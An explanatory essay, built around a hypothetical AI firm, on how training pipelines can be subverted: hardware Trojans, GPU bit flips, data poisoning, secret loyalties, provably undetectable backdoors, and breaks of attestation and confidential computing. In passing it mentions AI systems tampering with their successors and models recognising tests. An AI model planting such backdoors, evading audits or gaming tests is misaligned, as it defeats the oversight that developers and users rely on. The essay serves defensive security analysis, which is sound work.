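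The researchers tried this on a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running a model that recognises traffic signs. Replacing 30 weights made the model read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign 78% of the time when a small pattern appeared in the picture. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was around 94%, about the same as on an untampered accelerator. The Trojan added 0.24% to the circuitry and didn't slow the accelerator down.

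If Fenwick recorded a hash of Wren's weights, the hash would still match under this kind of attack, because the weights change only inside the chip. Fenwick could run the same model on other hardware and compare the answers, but it would notice a difference only if its test inputs happened to include the attacker's pattern.

Warnecke and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a chip whose circuits its owner can rewrite after manufacture, and they loaded the 30 weights by rewriting those circuits. A mass-produced accelerator has fixed circuits, so an attacker would also need a hidden way to load new values. The researchers argue that a designer could include one, but they didn't build it. Their model also had a far simpler task than writing software, since it only had to choose from a fixed list of signs.

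An attacker can also exploit rounding differences between unaltered chips. On a calculation whose exact answer is 1, an Nvidia A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues adjusted image models so that such differences would change a model's answer for a picture they had chosen.

The researchers tested three models on five Nvidia GPU setups. For nearly every pair of setups, they succeeded more than 94% of the time in altering a model to give one answer on one GPU and a different answer on the other. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original accuracy. Chen and colleagues did something similar with compilers, and a test on the wrong hardware can miss the error in the same way.

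This attacker has to control the model and doesn't touch the chip. The method became ineffective when the researchers targeted more than four pictures at once, so it produces only a few isolated errors. After one step of further training on clean data, at most 6% of the backdoors still worked.

### Why a chip is a poor place to hide a goal

Thompson's compiler could recognise Unix's login program because the program already existed when he wrote the attack. Someone who wants to build a new goal for Wren into an accelerator has no such target, because the designers finish the circuits before Fenwick fills Wren's file with random numbers. Nobody can know that early which weights will affect whether Wren tells users the truth, and another training run might put that behaviour in different weights.

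A Trojan working alone would have to identify how Wren represents its aims, then change them without damaging its abilities. Monitoring the numbers that pass through the chip wouldn't help much, because an accelerator multiplies and adds using the same circuits for a weight that affects Wren's honesty as for one that helps Wren close a bracket. Most weights don't have such distinct effects anyway, because behaviour usually depends on many of them together. Researchers find it hard to identify how a model represents its aims even with access to the whole model and plenty of computing power. A circuit small enough to hide would have neither, so this version of the threat is speculative.

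Some research suggests that flipping a few bits in a model can do more than break it. *TFL* (2026) cites an attack that bypassed the safety training of language models with fewer than 25 flips. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) claims that flipping one critical bit in a compressed model's file can bias its answers in a chosen direction. Measuring only lost accuracy can miss such effects, and *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) also concludes that accuracy doesn't fully describe the damage.

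These results weaken the claim that a bit flip can only wreck a model, but they don't solve the chip designer's problem, because the attacker needs the finished weights to choose which bits to flip. Bypassing safety training is also probably easier than adding a goal, because pretraining has already taught the model to produce the harmful text, and the attacker only has to weaken whatever stops the model from producing it.

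A designer could avoid this difficulty by leaving the goal out of the chip. The A2 Trojan gives a program full privileges on a processor, whether or not the machine is used for AI. With those privileges on one of Fenwick's servers, an outsider could copy Wren's weights, retrain the copy elsewhere until it had the goal they wanted, and write the new weights over the old ones. They could also alter the training examples in memory or edit the rule that scores Wren's attempts.

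*GPUBreach* (2026) shows that someone can get this kind of access through a hardware fault. The researchers used Rowhammer to change a GPU's page tables, the records that determine which program can use which part of memory. This let them read and write anywhere in the GPU's memory. They then leaked data, tampered with code unnoticed and gained greater privileges on the computer's main processor, all without needing to know what any model's weights meant.

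Researchers have shown that a hardware fault can give an attacker access and, in work on emergent misalignment, that a modest amount of further training can change a model's behaviour broadly. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated using the two together to give a model a lasting new goal, but the combination is plausible because each part works separately.

The attacker would still have to come back after the chip was in use, which gives Fenwick some chance to notice. If the attacker changed the weights on disk, they would no longer match the recorded hash. Swapping weights inside the chip, as in *Evil from Within*, would avoid that check, but a hidden circuit can hold only a few replacement weights. Thirty were enough to make a model misread a stop sign, but nobody knows how many it would take to give a model a broad new goal. Training also keeps changing the weights, so it might undo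 an early edit.

In an attack like this, the chip only gives the outsider access, and the goal comes from the outsider's data or retrained weights. An attacker who can get poisoned text into Fenwick's training data may not need to tamper with a chip.

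## Hidden behaviour planted through data and weights

Training data and saved weights are as much a part of Fenwick's supply chain as its chips and compilers, because other people write most of the data and own the disks that hold the weights. If Fenwick publishes the weights, other firms will build products on them, and the weights will become part of those firms' supply chains too. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out that people who download a model can't see how its publisher trained it.

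Miyazono argues in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* that tampering with a model's data, training or infrastructure is difficult or impossible to detect. He was arguing for a $250 million US government programme, and the evidence is more mixed than his claim suggests.

### Who might plant something, and what

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model perform worse or cost more to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. Fenwick would probably notice a sabotaged Wren because its test scores would fall, but a subverted Wren could score as well as before.

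The mildest form of subversion is a systematic bias, such as a tendency to favour one government. Anyone who asks the model enough political questions can find it. A basic backdoor is harder to find because it does nothing until a trigger appears. For example, Wren might write sound code for everyone except customers whose files contain a certain phrase. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger and would covertly work for a particular party's interests across many situations.

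Banerjee and Aarne call secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat, but they consider them a future danger because they think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme for anyone. Part of that judgement may already be out of date, since OpenAI's newest models show more signs of recognising tests. In a separate post, Banerjee says the danger depends on two assumptions he finds plausible but uncertain: that training can reliably give a model a chosen disposition, and that it is difficult to prove the model has it. The first assumption seems weaker, because OpenAI couldn't get GPT-6.1 Astra to behave as intended. Someone who wanted to make Wren loyal to them would have the same problem, usually with fewer chances to test the result.

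Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely. They also list terrorist groups and AI systems that tamper with their successors. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more by stealing data, as the LiteLLM attackers did.

They rank poisoned data above other ways into a model, partly because outsiders can try it without breaking in. Insiders may have even more success with it, because the data for later training probably gets less scrutiny than web text, where companies expect attacks. They also rank it higher because edits to the weights tend to leave traces, such as a jump in loss when noise is added. Crude edits do leave such traces, but Choudhary and colleagues have shown that a careful edit can be much harder to detect.

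Public examples of poisoning are few and fairly mild. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee describes another case that seems accidental. The training data for xAI's Grok 4 included many posts containing Pliny's tricks for getting past safeguards, and afterwards users could switch the safeguards off by typing the researcher's name with an exclamation mark in front. Evidence of successful political poisoning is scarcer. A Russian network of about 150 websites has published millions of articles written for AI companies' crawlers, but Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed what any model learned.

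### How much poison a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They normally used about 20 fragments of text per weight, so they trained the larger models on much more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They trained 72 models in total, including some smaller ones on half or double the usual amount of text.

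Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random fragments. This was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

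The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays constant, a larger training set helps the attacker because there are more places to plant them.

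Filtering may help less than one would hope. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9% of the poison, so an attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much. On Souly and colleagues' figures, that would be 250,000 documents, or 420 million fragments, which is still only 0.00042% of a training set of 100 trillion fragments. But investigators would be much more likely to notice a campaign of 250,000 similar documents than one of 250.

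The researchers found the same pattern when they further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could take control of a leading AI model. The largest model had 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour of little use to most attackers. The researchers put the documents into the training set themselves, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get them past a company's filters. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment,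 they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents, and a secret loyalty would be far more complex than gibberish.

### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Anyone who read one of those 250 documents would see that it ended in nonsense. Other poisoning methods are harder to spot. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Draganov and colleagues poisoned later-stage training data in *Phantom Transfer*. To test filtering, they told an AI model exactly how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like, but the model still failed to filter out the poisoned samples.

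Anthropic researchers found a related effect, which they call subliminal learning. They instructed one model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. The effect occurs only if both models start from the same base model, so Fenwick would be at risk mainly if it trained Wren on text from a tampered copy of Wren.

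In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues went further by leaving the planted behaviour out of the training data. Banerjee describes two of their experiments. In one, they trained a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his birthplace and favourite composer, none of which identified him on its own. The model took on a Hitler persona and behaved badly on a broad range of subjects. In the other, they trained a model on the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the killer from the first film.

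The second model learned its trigger and its bad behaviour by generalising, presumably from text about the films in its pretraining data. A reviewer could therefore approve every example and still miss the backdoor. But an attacker would probably need inside access to the later training data.

### What "undetectable" means

The data can look harmless, and Fenwick may not be able to find the backdoor in the finished model either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no practical inspection of the model can find a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by slightly altering the application.

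Let $h$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde{h}$ a model with the backdoor. A test $D$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a feasible (polynomial) time, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length as the key gets longer. No practical test can then do noticeably better than guessing.

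A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier that a tester can't detect just by giving the model inputs and reading its answers. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a circuit that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit sets the model's output. A tester would have to forge a signature to activate the circuit. Someone with access to the weights still can't find an input that activates it, but they might notice the circuit itself.

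The second result allows the tester to see everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer used. It covers far fewer models. They have one hidden layer, whose weights stay random while training adjusts only the output layer. In one version, the model's answer is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ at random. A dishonest one can draw them so that, for some secret $s$, every $g_i\cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to the input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the answer. Distinguishing these vectors from honest ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.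 For another kind of one-layer network, the proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of random data, is hard.

Neither result directly covers Wren, which writes text and has many trained layers. Still, the signature method suggests that questioning alone could never rule out a backdoor in Wren, because a trainer could in principle make the model check prompts for a signature. The stronger result, about testers who can see the weights, gives much less reason to think that inspecting Wren is hopeless. Planting either backdoor requires running the training or editing the model.

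Later work has moved closer to the models that people use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger guarantee to language models by assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far from practical, and even the honest model has to contain scrambled circuits. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover a class of deep networks whose random first layer never changes. Their altered and honest models are so alike statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. But their backdoor only lets its owner find different inputs that produce nearly the same output. They also report that, with the 2022 lattice method, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger attacks of the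 same kind than the key provides.

Choudhary and colleagues altered trained image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to some of the weights and covering it with random noise. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the model. Across all their tests, three detectors did little better than guessing. The altered models lost roughly 1.5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy. The proof compares each altered model with a clean copy with added noise, so it doesn't show that the altered file looks like the original, and an auditor who had the original's hash would notice the change immediately.

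### What inspectors can find

An attacker who can only poison data has fewer ways to hide. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) notes that poisoned examples work by teaching a model to recognise the trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. The attack works only if the model can learn the rule for the trigger, and in that case the defender can learn it too. The proof applies when the attacker's rule enters training only through the labels that mark which examples are triggers, so it doesn't cover attackers who tailor the inputs themselves to a secret key.

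Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using inputs of 16 numbers. With one rule, the backdoor activated if the number in a single secret position was high. The attacked models learned this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. With that rule, the attacked models and the defenders both scored about 50% on new inputs, the same as guessing.

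The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and Fenwick wouldn't have any if it didn't know that Wren contained a backdoor. Kaneko also tried collecting examples with an automatic search of the attacked model. This usually worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten. The search used the response the attacker had planted, which Fenwick might not know.

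In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it for worrying behaviour. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. Banerjee and Aarne also say that looking inside a model can often reveal backdoors that questioning misses. Miyazono's claim that there are no known strategies for detecting such attacks is therefore too strong. But a laboratory that finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or its methods missed it.

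### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing your hands removes germs you can't see, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this analogy for a way to remove backdoors. One of their examples is a program that adds numbers, with answers that wrap around after some limit, and gets 15% of inputs wrong. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

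$$(x+u)+(y-u)$$

using the unreliable program for all three steps. If the errors fall at random, each attempt is right about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3\approx0.61$. The user repeats this with new values of $u$ and takes the most common answer. The user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong, but the errors no longer matter much.

This works because a known rule connects the correct answer for one input to the correct answers for other inputs. The paper's proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, including linear functions and polynomials. Nobody knows such a rule for writing software or giving honest advice, so Fenwick can't apply the method to Wren.

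Fenwick could instead train Wren a little more on clean data, which sometimes weakens a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues found that this had inconsistent effects on theirs. Miyazono cites a 2024 experiment in which models learned to put flaws in code when the prompt indicated a certain year, and kept doing so after standard safety training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary further training doesn't change it. A network rewritten this way might look suspicious, but the proof shows that further training can't guarantee that a backdoor is removed.

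### The argument for keeping records

Suppose Fenwick questions Wren at length, inspects its weights and trains it further on clean data. Questioning can't rule out a backdoor with a secret trigger. Inspecting the weights can reveal some backdoors, but finding none is weak evidence that none exist. The further training may not remove a backdoor. To be more confident that Wren has no backdoor, Fenwick also needs to know how Wren was made.

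The successful audits limit this argument but don't refute it. They show that inspection is worth doing, especially when auditors have the training data, and no one has proved that it must fail on a model like Wren. The argument therefore supports keeping records as well as inspecting, but not relying on records alone, because an accurate record could describe a training run full of poisoned data.

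The two also work well together. If Fenwick could prove that Wren came from the recorded code and data, with honestly chosen random numbers, it could rule out backdoors that depend on editing the weights or rigging those numbers. Poisoned data would remain a risk, but Kaneko's result gives inspectors more hope there.

### Signed checkpoints and data records

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. To sign one, Fenwick calculates its hash and uses a secret key to produce a signature for that hash. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the file hasn't changed since the keyholder signed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints throughout development and regularly comparing the model customers are using with the approved version. An intruder who replaced Wren with a doctored model couldn't produce a valid signature for it without the key.

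A data record lists what went into training. It would give the address and collection time of each web page, and name the model that wrote any AI-generated text. It would also describe every filter and change Fenwick applied. Fenwick could keep the data on storage that nobody can overwrite, with hashes to reveal substitutions. It could also plant a few documents that its filters should reject, to check that nobody has weakened the filters.

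| What happens | Would signed checkpoints catch it? | Would data records catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps or edits the saved weights | Yes, if someone checks the signature | No |
| Someone changes a dataset after approval | No | Yes, if someone compares the hashes |
| A poisoned web page gets past the filters | No | No, but they could help trace it later |
| A contractor sends poisoned answers | No | No, but they could show who sent them |
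| A trainer rigs the random numbers | No | No |
| The keyholder signs a doctored model | No | Only if the records expose the different training |

Fenwick would need an extra safeguard for the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several servers could generate them together so that the result is random as long as one server is honest.

Keeping a full history of training takes far more resources than signing. Wren's weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with during training. Banerjee and Aarne discuss keeping a snapshot of every step, including the weights before and after each update, and warn that storage would be a major obstacle. If Wren's weights take up 16 gigabytes and training has 100,000 steps, saving one copy per step would take 1.6 million gigabytes. Fenwick will probably have to save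 far fewer copies, leaving the steps between them unrecorded.

A reliable data record would also allow a more ambitious check. Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of compute, and Fenwick might need to know what behaviour to look for. The check would also miss a backdoor like the one in the Terminator experiment if the trigger never appeared in the data.

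### When one insider is in control

All these records depend on the people who keep them. An insider who is allowed to approve data can approve poisoned data, and the signature will be valid. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise important changes and that someone independent check the model before release. This helps if the approvers are independent, but the attackers in the second LiteLLM attack used stolen accounts to get past such a rule. A chief executive may not need to steal an account, because the second approver works for them.

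Junior engineers are a risk too, since they handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives. Splitting knowledge of the filters between teams would make it harder for one engineer to design poisoned data that passes them all, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that this leaves only a few people who understand the whole system. The law may not be much of a deterrent, since Banerjee and Aarne know of no US court that has decided whether the main computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

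Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a warning about unaccountable leaders. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Volkswagen had installed the software itself, so a signature check would have found nothing wrong. If Fenwick's founder gave Wren a secret loyalty in the same way, a person would still have chosen Wren's initial goals, but the other fifty-nine people at Fenwick would believe that Wren was following the page they had written together.

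## Proving which code and data were used

Fenwick's own records are weak evidence against its founder, who can tell someone to change them. Better evidence would come from a source that neither the founder nor the data-centre operator controls. The two main ways to get it are to have the machine sign a statement about what it ran, or to have someone else repeat part of the training and check whether the results agree.

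### How attestation works

Most of Fenwick's engineers have never visited the data centre where Wren trains. Attestation should let them check remotely which software a server there has started.

The chipmaker first burns a secret number into tiny fuses in the processor during manufacturing. The chip later derives a private signing key from this number. The chipmaker also issues a certificate to confirm that the matching public key belongs to one of its genuine chips.

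When someone turns the server on, a short program built into the chip runs first. This is the root of trust, the first component in a chain of checks, and nothing else in the chain checks it. It calculates a hash of the next program before starting it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on through the firmware and operating system to Fenwick's training code. A common method keeps one running value, $m$, and updates it at each stage:

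$$m_{\text{new}} = H\big(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{next program})\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two values end to end. Each new value depends on the old one, so a later program can add to the record but can't erase an earlier entry.

Fenwick then sends the server a random number it has never used before. The chip signs a report containing this number and the final value of $m$, so the operator can't resend an old report. Fenwick checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificate and compares $m$ with the value it expects. To cover the data too, the training program can hash the examples it reads and the weights it produces, and add both hashes to the report.

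At every step, Fenwick has to believe somebody:

| Step | Whom Fenwick has to believe |
|---|---|
| Setting the secret | The chipmaker, its factory and whoever issues its certificates |
| Measuring each program | The authors of every earlier program in the chain, since a faulty one could record the wrong hash |
| Signing the report | Everyone who has had access to the chip, since one of them might have extracted the key |
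| Comparing the values | Whoever built the reference copy, and the makers of their compiler |

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD does this for virtual machines, which are simulated computers that let several customers share one server. A small security processor on the same chip creates the encryption keys, measures the customer's software and signs the report. The customer no longer has to trust the operator's administrators or the software that runs the virtual machines, but still has to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, and wrote security firmware that nobody can exploit. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, yet they say that it replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

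The chain of checks therefore ends with the chipmaker. If someone at AMD or its factory had tampered with the security processor, it could sign a false report with a valid signature.

Even an accurate report shows Fenwick only which program ran. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", and point out that the hardware will measure a backdoored program as accurately as a clean one. If Fenwick had installed the tampered LiteLLM package in its own reference copy, the expected and reported values would have matched. If its scoring rule rewarded Wren for deleting tests, the report would correctly show that Wren had trained under that rule.

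### Confidential computing on accelerators

Attestation is usually a feature of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. Running programs in a TEE is called confidential computing. The chip encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the operator never has, and checks for attempts to alter that memory.

Nvidia added this feature to its accelerators with the Hopper generation and extended it in the next, Blackwell. The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains that each GPU has its own key in fuses and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. To provide the protection, the GPU also needs an Intel or AMD main processor with a TEE, and according to *C8s* (2026) the whole arrangement is anchored in that processor. The protected virtual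 machine starts on the processor, and its driver then agrees on an encryption key with the GPU and checks the GPU's attestation. Only then can the customer's programs run on the GPU. Fenwick would therefore have to trust both Nvidia and either Intel or AMD.

When everything works, Blackwell's protection covers the model's weights, users' prompts and the generated text, both in memory and on the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Hopper's eight-GPU mode left the traffic between GPUs unencrypted. In both generations, one protected virtual machine can have at most eight GPUs. A training run on several hundred would need dozens of these machines, and Fenwick would have to attest each one and encrypt the traffic between them.

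Nvidia's threat model, the list of attacks it tries to stop, covers software attacks, attempts to bring back old firmware, and "basic" physical attacks. It excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks and denial of service, so the operator can always switch off Fenwick's machine. AMD also excludes denial of service, most leaks through timing and shared parts of the processor, and invasive physical attacks. Research that builds on these systems usually has the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of large generative models, assumes that Nvidia's H100 is trustworthy and excludes attacks that tap the memory or swap one GPU for another.

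These exclusions put a customer like Fenwick in an odd position because, as Asad and colleagues explain, the company that owns the building usually also runs the software on the servers. The design is meant to protect the customer from that company's software, but it depends on the same company not to tamper with the running machine by hand.

Nvidia's system is also hard for outsiders to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only one component, a driver module, had public source code, so the researchers had to infer how some other parts worked. A later security study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that the system encrypts the commands sent to the GPU but not some of the bookkeeping data around them. The researchers still considered the system a major step forward.

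### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 three academic projects broke TEEs by putting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory module and its slot. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and their collaborators.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
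|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Second-hand electronics | An attestation key from a fully trusted Intel machine |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer kind | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

All three exploited the same weakness in how the processors encrypt data on its way to memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise a value when it reappears, even though they can't read it directly. WireTap and TEE.fail used these repetitions to work out secret keys. Battering RAM interfered more actively, making two addresses lead to the same place in memory so that the attacker could reach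 protected data through the wrong one.

Intel's earlier technology for personal computers resisted this because the encryption changed with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up that protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Nvidia took more care with the link between the GPU and the main processor, where the encryption changes with every message.

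TEE.fail requires both physical access to the server and control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A dishonest data-centre operator would have both, but a passing thief is unlikely to control the kernel. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or government surveillance could provide access to the motherboard, and that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

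WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks secrecy, whereas Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. The difference matters less when the secret is an attestation key, because whoever has the key can sign false statements about what a machine ran. Chuang and colleagues signed such statements with their stolen Intel key. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running AI programs without any protection. They didn't have to break into an Nvidia chip, because the system relied on the Intel processor to show that the GPU's report came from the same machine.

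Guards at Fenwick's data centre are also less useful than they seem, because an attacker can buy a server of the right type, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign reports for an unprotected machine elsewhere. Fenwick could instead accept reports only from a list of individual processors known to be in guarded buildings, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. But the operator is the obvious candidate to compile that list, and Fenwick was trying to avoid having to trust the operator.

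The manufacturers' replies were brief. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the KU Leuven group the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also left the company's position on physical attacks unchanged. After Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported that Intel mentioned a memory-encryption feature on some of its processors that could help, and urged customers to protect their machines physically.

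Neither company had promised to stop these attacks, and Asad and colleagues argue that the results confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. But Nvidia's white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, includes among its goals preventing interposers on DDR memory from leaking data or code. It leaves protecting that memory to the processor makers, whose threat models exclude such attacks. Fenwick could read the white paper and reasonably expect a protection that no company in the chain provides.

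Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it could not change the memory-encryption engine of existing processors with a firmware update, so the researchers expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Attacks in 2026 that need only software

An attacker who has to tamper with hardware by hand can compromise only a limited number of servers. Several attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, which makes them more worrying for Fenwick. Most of them affect AMD processors.

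In an attack called Fabricked, a malicious host misdirects memory traffic inside the processor while the server starts. Tom's Hardware reports that this lets the host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports, and that it worked every time in the researchers' tests. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which seems to describe the same flaw, offers or promises fixes for some Zen 5 processors. *Staleus* (2026) describes an attack that makes the security processor and the main cores read different contents from the same memory. The host can then read and write data inside a virtual machine that has passed attestation. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack on the integrity of AMD's protected virtual machines through the part of the processor that tracks a program's temporary data.

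*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) may report the most damaging result for attestation itself. AMD mixes the version number of its security firmware with a secret seed in the chip to produce the signing key, so each version has a different key. This should stop an operator from running old, flawed firmware while claiming to run the new version. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from AMD's Milan server processor using software alone. An attacker with the seed can calculate the key for any version, so a machine running version 9, for instance, could sign a report that it runs version 10.

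Milan was the first generation with this form of attestation, and extracting one chip's seed doesn't reveal the seeds of others. AMD has also been more willing to fix firmware than to address interposer attacks. In August 2026 it announced fixes for another reported problem with its security processor, though it considered that attack physical and out of scope (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026).

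Confidential computing still makes tampering harder, since an ordinary administrator can no longer read or edit everything on a server. In May, NIST published a draft blueprint for using it with AI workloads, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026). Fenwick should treat a valid report as good evidence that a careless operator or an ordinary criminal hasn't tampered with the system, but as much weaker evidence that a state hasn't.

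### Repeating part of the training

An outside auditor could check Wren's training without trusting the original machines. Suppose the run has 100,000 steps and Fenwick saves a checkpoint every 1,000, which divides the run into 100 segments. Fenwick gives the auditor hashes of the code, the starting weights, every checkpoint and the data for each segment. The auditor then picks five segments at random and asks for their files. For each segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, runs the recorded code on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

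Fenwick has to hand over the hashes before it learns which segments the auditor will check. Otherwise it could prepare genuine files for those five segments and leave the rest doctored.

Repeating five segments adds 5% to the computing bill, or $100,000 for a run that cost $2 million. Storing checkpoints at this spacing is also affordable. To restart training exactly, a checkpoint must include the weights and the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight. At 16 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of Wren's eight billion weights takes 128 gigabytes, and 100 checkpoints take about 13 terabytes.

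As with inspecting chips, checking a sample catches widespread changes much more easily than isolated ones, which is a serious limitation here. If an intruder replaces Wren's weights once, halfway through training, every later segment will start from the altered weights and reproduce correctly when rerun. Only the segment where the replacement happened will fail, and the auditor has a 5% chance of picking it.

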